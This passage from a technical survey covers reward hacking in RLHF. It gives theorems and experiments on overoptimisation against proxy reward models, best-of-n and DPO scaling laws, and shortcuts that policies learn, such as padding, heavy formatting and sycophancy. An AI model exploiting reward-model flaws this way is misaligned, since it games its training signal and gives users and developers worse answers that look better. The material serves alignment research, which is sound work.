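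El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for such thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.99, selection should be no stricter than the top 14%. The rule is cautious, since for the flaw in the table it would stop selection at the top 32%, far short of the peak.

### Extreme errors at little KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail to contain reward errors if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

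Their proof constructs a policy. Let $T$ be the probability that an answer from the reference model scores above some high threshold $t$. Multiply the probability of every such answer by the same factor, so that together they now have probability $c/t$, and scale all the other answers down to make room. A share $c/t$ of the answers now scores at least $t$, so the average score rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence is at most

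$$D \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,T}.$$

Raising the threshold $t$ shrinks the factor $c/t$ and increases $\log(1/T)$. If scores have an exponential tail, $\log(1/T)$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the KL divergence approaches a constant. If the tail is heavy, $\log(1/T)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence falls to zero. Here are the exact KL divergences, in nats, for adding about one point to the average score ($c = 1$).

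| Threshold $t$ | Probability given to answers above it | Power-law tail, $T = t^{-3}$ | Exponential tail, $T = e^{-t}$ | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

Since $c$ can be any number, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. If extreme errors cause the heavy tail and quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to it can't have noticeably higher average quality. The proxy reward is then huge but the answers are about as good as before, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for this result.

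The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, and quality might grow too. They worry more about training that holds divergence at a fixed target, where a policy might let the quality of its other answers fall and use the divergence this frees for more extreme errors.

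They also measured the tails of two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for adversarial texts found none that would make the construction worthwhile. A policy that produced the best-scoring text 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails elsewhere.

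Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Yet in experiments with small reward models, quality fell under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that real errors are not independent of quality.

### Errors tied to quality

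Selecting for higher scores can lower quality even when the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality, if the distribution of those errors depends on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The reward model is exact except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where its error has mean zero and standard deviation 2. Answers that score above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.7, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.3, because most of those scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which errors still average zero at every level of quality but have the thickest tail for the worst answers. Selecting for ever higher scores then lowers average quality without limit.

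A more systematic kind of dependence arises when the score omits something that competes with what it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, which here is their sum. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and none of the four can fall below zero.

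| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, a unit of resource spent on revenue adds seven times as much utility as a unit spent on diversity, so raising the proxy also raises utility. The two benefits are equal when every attribute is at 5. Past that point, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility, and the last few gains lower it the most. This happens without any noise, and even though the proxy measures both of its attributes perfectly.

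Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version, which assumes that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimising a fixed proxy without limit eventually takes utility below any chosen level if the proxy omits an attribute that can fall far enough. They also proved that, near the starting state, raising the proxy raises utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource and the system wastes nothing. The table shows both results, in its upper and lower halves.

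A language model's answer also has limited resources, such as its length and the reader's patience. But training can improve several qualities at once, and a policy that can still improve in this way need not sacrifice accuracy to gain fluency. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the economic argument to any optimised AI agent with limited resources. It proves, under five axioms, that such an agent will put less than the ideal effort into aspects of quality that nobody evaluates, though this can still be more effort than the reference model put in.

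### Proxies that nobody could misuse

One could try to avoid all these cases by finding a proxy whose increase never lowers true quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

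$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Their main theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all the small changes to it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is constant.

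For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its answer probabilities. Policies with the same average proxy reward therefore lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different averages are parallel. The same is true of true quality. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards have the same tilt, some small change to the policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering average true quality.

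A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable under the theorem. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives B has an average quality of 1 and an average score of 1. A policy that gives C 40% of the time and A otherwise has a lower average quality, 0.8, but a higher average score, 1.2. This reversal makes the proxy hackable, although maximising it leads to C, the best answer. The quality of the KL-penalised optimum also never falls as the penalty is weakened.

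Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, and neither does limiting KL divergence from the reference model, because the restricted set still contains an open region. A finite set of policies can avoid the problem. For example, the proxy above never reverses an order if the only options are always A, always B or always C. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms is worth more than cleaning the attic but earns less reward.

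Skalse and colleagues stated that, for any true reward, every finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently allows a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem by adding a condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward that isn't constant either rises or falls throughout, so two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order. The corrected theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that a reward model trained on comparisons would be one.

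Hackability is a worst-case property. A reward is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, even if training would never encounter that reversal. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the definition also covers excellent behaviour that scores badly, which is hardly a danger. They warn that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

### Starting from a good policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a weaker standard, defined relative to the reference model from which optimisation starts. A reward is a proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with true quality is positive over the reference model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true quality than the reference model. By this definition, the proxy for A, B and C does not cause reward hacking. Neither does a heavy-tailed independent error,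 although optimisation then fails to improve true quality.

An example from Gans meets the definition of hacking. The reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer is rare but scores highest. Weighted by the reference model's probabilities, the correlation between score and quality is still 0.88. As the KL coefficient $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal policy's average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86, then falls towards 0.40.

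A positive correlation does guarantee the initial rise. For the KL-penalised optimum,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(q, r),$$

so quality improves exactly as long as score and quality have a positive covariance among the answers of the *current* policy. The correlation under the reference model settles the direction of the first step and nothing more. In the earlier example about South Africa's president, where the reward model overrated a courteous reply that named nobody, the covariance changes sign at $\beta = 0.47$, when the policy gives the right answer 63% of the time. By then the wrong name has become uncommon. Up to that point most of the rise in the score came from replacing wrong answers. Afterwards, it comes mainly from replacing right answers with empty ones.

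*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimised for a proxy. The possible policies form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which its average increases fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each new face forces another change of direction, which could also start a decline. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small.

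In simulations of small environments such as grids and trees, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure is weak evidence about language models, because the rewards were random blends and optimisation began from a policy that acted at random, whereas a fine-tuned model already has many of the easy improvements.

Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, training should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below a threshold set by that angle. This rule prevented every decline in true reward in the simulations, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule stops training when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most would still be rising.

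Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem limits the damage by a different measure. Let $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviations of quality and score under the reference model. For a single prompt, any policy satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[q]}{\sigma_q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]-1,$$

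provided that it gives no answer which the reference model never gives. To see why, split the score into a part proportional to quality and a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality. Changing the answers' probabilities can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of its standard deviations. If the score has risen by more than that could explain, quality must have risen too.

The actual loss can be close to the worst case that the bound allows. In Gans's example, a policy that always gives the worst answer has a $\chi^2$ divergence of 49. The bound allows a loss of 2.4 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.2. The $\chi^2$ divergence is also large in Kwa and colleagues' construction, where the KL divergence is small. With the power-law tail and a threshold of 1,000, $\chi^2$ is about 1,000 and KL is 0.013 nats. This is one reason to use regularisers other than KL,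 such as the Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The initial fine-tuned model averaged 16.4, but training on a smaller reward model without any penalty produced a policy that averaged 9.2. Independent errors could hardly lower quality that far below its starting point, so the smaller model's errors must have favoured bad answers.

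Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on ordinary answers. This is a poor guide to regret, which is the gap in true quality between the best policy and the trained one. Suppose true quality ranges from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 2. If the reference model produces that answer once in a thousand times, the reward model's average error is 0.002. But a policy that maximises the score always gives the worthless answer, and its divergence from the reference model is only 6.9 nats.

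In principle, a small enough error guarantees low regret. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and the reference model gives every answer a probability of at least $p$, maximising the score loses at most $\varepsilon/p$ in quality. For language, no achievable error rate would make this bound useful, because $p$ can be extremely small. The adversarial text that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of around $10^{-582}$ under the reference model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' errors with the regret of policies optimised against them, and found outliers from the expected relationship under best-of-n sampling.

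The direction of an error in the learned reward matters as well as its size. Training makes underrated answers rarer, which wastes an opportunity, but it makes overrated answers common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) notes that most cases in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking involve overrated behaviour. Averaging the reward's error over ordinary answers treats both kinds of error alike.

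*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A second result, Goldilocks' Law, shows that however little information proxies are allowed to carry, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Neither theorem gives the safe amount of optimisation for a particular reward model, which depends on that model's errors on answers that the reference model rarely gives.

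## Measurements of how much optimisation a learned reward can bear

Researchers can find by experiment how far a policy can safely be optimised against a given reward model. Having people judge the policy's answers at many levels of optimisation would require many paid judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model whose score, the gold reward, counts as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgements and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As optimisation increased, the gold reward on average rose and then fell, while the proxy reward, which is the smaller model's score, kept rising. They called this overoptimisation.

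### The founding experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most experiments the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimised it by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO, and used a KL penalty in only one set of runs. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1.

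KL divergence from the starting policy measured the amount of optimisation. For best-of-n it follows from $n$ alone. Rank the reference model's answers by proxy score and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. If ties are rare, then

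$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log (n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.4 nats for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. Once $n$ is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward $R$ followed simple curves in the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

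The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak.

| Method | Condition | Peak at | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ | $d = \alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

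Take invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.24$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3.6 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10.0 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| 20.1 | 1.4 billion | −0.54 | 1.08 |

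The gain from best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers. Drawing 1,000 answers takes nearly seven times as many samples and gives a slightly worse result. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 20.1 nats and is gone by 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the curve predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation. Neither form comes from a theory. Independent normal errors in the proxy would slow the rise without ever reversing it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from.

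The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a much lower gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, small reductions in it have a large effect. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.24 to 0.20 raises the peak from 1.08 to 1.48 and moves it from 20 to 55 nats.

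More data also helped, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss on test pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. This would be useful because test loss is easy to measure, but a later result counts against the finding. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a 32B gold model as the standard. They saved copies of one judge during its training. A copy that agreed with the gold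 model on 79.2% of test pairs produced a policy that the gold model rated higher than the policy from a later copy, which agreed on 82.3%.

Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2B policy with a 6B one and found that size made little difference to overoptimisation. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule. In one series of runs by Raychev and colleagues, with judges that reason before giving a verdict, the gold rating of a 4B policy peaked around step 320 and that of an 8B policy around step 130. The two results may be compatible, since one is measured in KL divergence and the other in training steps, but a developer who reuses a training schedule on a larger policy could train past the peak.

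At any given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its only useful effect was to make training settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping early would also have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning had a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit measured for one method therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

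The fitted curve also predicts the effect of collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the reward model. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, the gold reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. With the invented constants, four rounds would raise it from 1.08 to 2.57 at $d = 4.48$. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

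### How many peaks a curve can have

If gold reward can have only one peak, a developer can increase $n$ until quality starts to fall and then stop. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that there is only one peak for best-of-n and for a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers. According to their theorem, which covers any bounded true reward, average quality changes direction at most once: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

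The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise.

| Answers drawn | 1 | 3 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Quality falls, rises and falls again. The proof uses a result about how often an average can change sign, but that result holds only for a fixed function, and here the function changes with $n$. A narrower claim does hold for best-of-n: if quality rises and then falls as proxy score increases, average quality has at most one peak. The same is true of the KL-penalised optimum.

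Khalaf and colleagues give an example that meets this condition. Quality is scaled so that the best possible answer is worth 1, and is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, where $u$ is again the answer's rank by proxy score. Average quality is then proportional to $n/\big((n+12)(n+13)\big)$. It rises from 0.19 for a single answer to 0.68 at $n = 12$ or 13, then falls to 0.27 at $n = 100$. It falls because a large $n$ selects from the top 8% of answers by proxy score, the only range in which a higher score means lower quality.

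They also trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model trained on human preferences. Overoptimisation was more pronounced with less data, and when they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Some proxies made answers worse from the start, so the best choice was $n = 1$. In a few runs the gold reward fell or stayed flat at first and recovered only at large $n$, so a developer who stopped at the first fall would have missed the recovery.

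They propose finding the best $n$ from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. Another option is to choose among the $n$ answers at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, and tune $\lambda$. In their experiments, this reached the same peak quality, and quality then stayed nearly level as $n$ grew. Both options need some access to true quality, or to a judge good enough to stand in for it.

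### Methods with no separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They tested DPO and two variants with differently shaped losses: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of the KL coefficient. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset.

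Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. Under weak KL constraints, the 6.9B models often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1B model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The effect of size agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for proxy reward models.

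Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas.

This happens because, for a given reference model, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities the policy gives the two compared answers. Suppose the reference model gives two answers to a prompt equal probability, and the data contain one vote for each. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and spends the other 98% on a third answer that nobody has judged. In a toy problem with a single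 comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. They also found little or no relationship between how accurately a DPO or SLiC model ranked held-out answers and its win rate.

### How the peak depends on data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a law for the effect of data, in which the best attainable gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats.

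Their model treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy does not depend on quality, so its average gain is zero. Two arguments bound from above the gain $\Delta$ of any policy trained on the comparisons.

The KL budget gives one cap. By a standard inequality, moving $K$ nats away from a distribution can raise the average of a quantity $f$ to at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Applied to $t$ times the gain, for any positive $t$, this gives

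$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{and choosing } t = \frac{\sqrt{2K}}{\sigma} \text{ gives}\qquad \Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The other limit on the gain comes from the amount of data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest. At best, it can find the top answer among the roughly $2pM$ that are both compared and relevant. The highest of $N$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

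To show that a policy can come close to the upper bound, Aouad and colleagues use all $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their full order. The policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers at random and picks the best. Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the policy falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$ when $M$ and $K$ are both large. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form of the law.

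The attainable gain therefore grows very slowly with the amount of data. Squaring $M$ doubles $\log M$ and multiplies the gain by only $\sqrt2$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by about 41%, and only if the KL budget also doubled. The factor can be larger when few answers are relevant to any one prompt. With $p = 0.001$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the upper bound.

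The theory explains why true reward stops rising with further optimisation, but not why it can then fall. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, so the expected proxy reward always equals the expected true reward, and KL divergence beyond the useful amount neither helps nor harms. Trained reward models fall short of this estimate, so optimising against them can make answers worse.

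Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model from NVIDIA to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then optimised over 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each formula explains, for the 0.6B proxies with noise-free labels and best-of-n.

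| Peak gain grows in line with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the 0.6B proxies, a plain logarithm fits about as well, and very slightly better with noisy labels, although the noise-free results for the two larger proxies favour the square root. Each fit also uses ten models and includes a free starting level. The factor of $\sqrt2$ therefore comes from the theory, not the measurements, even though the largest $M$ is nearly the square of the smallest (600 squared is 360,000). Since these fits vary only $M$, they don't test the trade-off between data and KL budget. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning.

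### A gold model is not a person

The case for gold models rests on an analogy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a small model imitating a strong reward model resembles a large model imitating people, whose judgement is more complex than any model can represent. Gold models make clean measurement possible, but each gives one consistent ranking, so the disagreements and hidden criteria in human data disappear. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between people's labels and what they really want.

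Their gold and proxy models were also both versions of GPT-3, and models with a common origin may make the same mistakes. A policy that exploited a shared flaw would raise both scores, which would look like real improvement. If so, the curves peak too late and overstate how much optimisation is safe. For example, from 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the proxy picked one about a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

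Researchers check gold models against human preferences. The 8B gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched human labels 75.2% of the time, and the 32B model that Raychev and colleagues used matched the order of Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs. Both figures are respectable, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other slightly less often on their own task. But people wrote all the Reddit stories, and a high score on ordinary text doesn't show that a gold model can judge text that a policy has optimised. The falling part of the curve depends on those judgements.

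Raychev and colleagues used a different AI judge, with 235 billion parameters, to check their gold model's ranking of optimised policies. The gold model had preferred policies trained by judges that give only a verdict to policies trained by judges that reason first. In the two settings they rechecked, the lead was 135 and 269 Elo points, which would normally mean winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. The second judge preferred the policies trained by verdict-only judges in 17 of 40 and 25 of 40 comparisons. The sample is too small to overturn the ranking, but it gives little support for leads of that size. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the policy that the gold model preferred began with the same line.

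In the same study, the weakest of the five KL constraints tested gave the highest gold rating. Without human readers, nobody can tell whether the resulting stories were better or whether the policy had learned to produce something that the gold model overrates.

None of the curves described here was measured using people's judgements of optimised answers. Rafailov and colleagues came closest by training on human choices, but they used GPT-4 to judge the answers. For evidence from people, they cite user studies by Dubois and colleagues, whose AlpacaFarm project simulates human feedback.

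## The shortcuts that models learn from rewards

Gold reward curves measure how far quality falls, but they don't show how the answers change. Policies tend to learn a few familiar shortcuts. They write longer and more heavily formatted answers, agree with the user, or argue persuasively for wrong conclusions. The usual explanation is that people favour some feature of an answer, the reward model learns to overrate it, and training then makes the policy produce it more often.

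Researchers can test each of these steps by editing one feature of an answer, checking whether people's choices and the reward model's score change, then training a policy and counting how often the feature appears. Few studies do all of this, and the evidence is often weakest for the claim that people's judgements are at fault. It matters which step went wrong, because more careful annotators won't help if the reward model has overgeneralised from sound judgements. Researchers can sometimes work backwards from the behaviour instead. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its training data, described how the company Goodfire had used that data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

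### Length and formatting

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies with RLHF in three settings and found that answers tended to grow longer. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that most of the gain in reward came from the shift towards longer answers. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the fine-tuned model. Either longer answers were better, or the AI judge that measured the improvement shared the reward model's bias towards length.

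Policy training amplifies majority preferences, so a slight preference for longer answers in the comparisons is enough to make a model favour them heavily, even if no annotator strongly prefers length. Suppose the longer answer wins 56% of the time and the reward model learns only to reward length. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often, the optimal policy under the KL penalty writes long ones 92% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

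In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models also favoured formatting such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biased comparisons making up less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a significant formatting bias. Adding bullet points is easier than improving an answer, and both best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of DPO exploited the reward model's bias.

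It is less clear whether people's own tastes are to blame. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and AI judges picked the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and disagreed with people about 40% of the time. On average, the five features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

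A reward model can learn a shortcut when some feature accompanies quality in the training data. Longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for, so people who choose them for their content also make the data favour length. The reward model can't distinguish content from length unless the data includes comparisons where the better answer isn't the longer one. For length and formatting, experiments give strong evidence that biased data produces a biased reward model, which then changes the policy, but a human fondness for padding explains only part of the bias.

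### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement, has a better-documented human source. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label features of each answer, then fitted a regression to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors.

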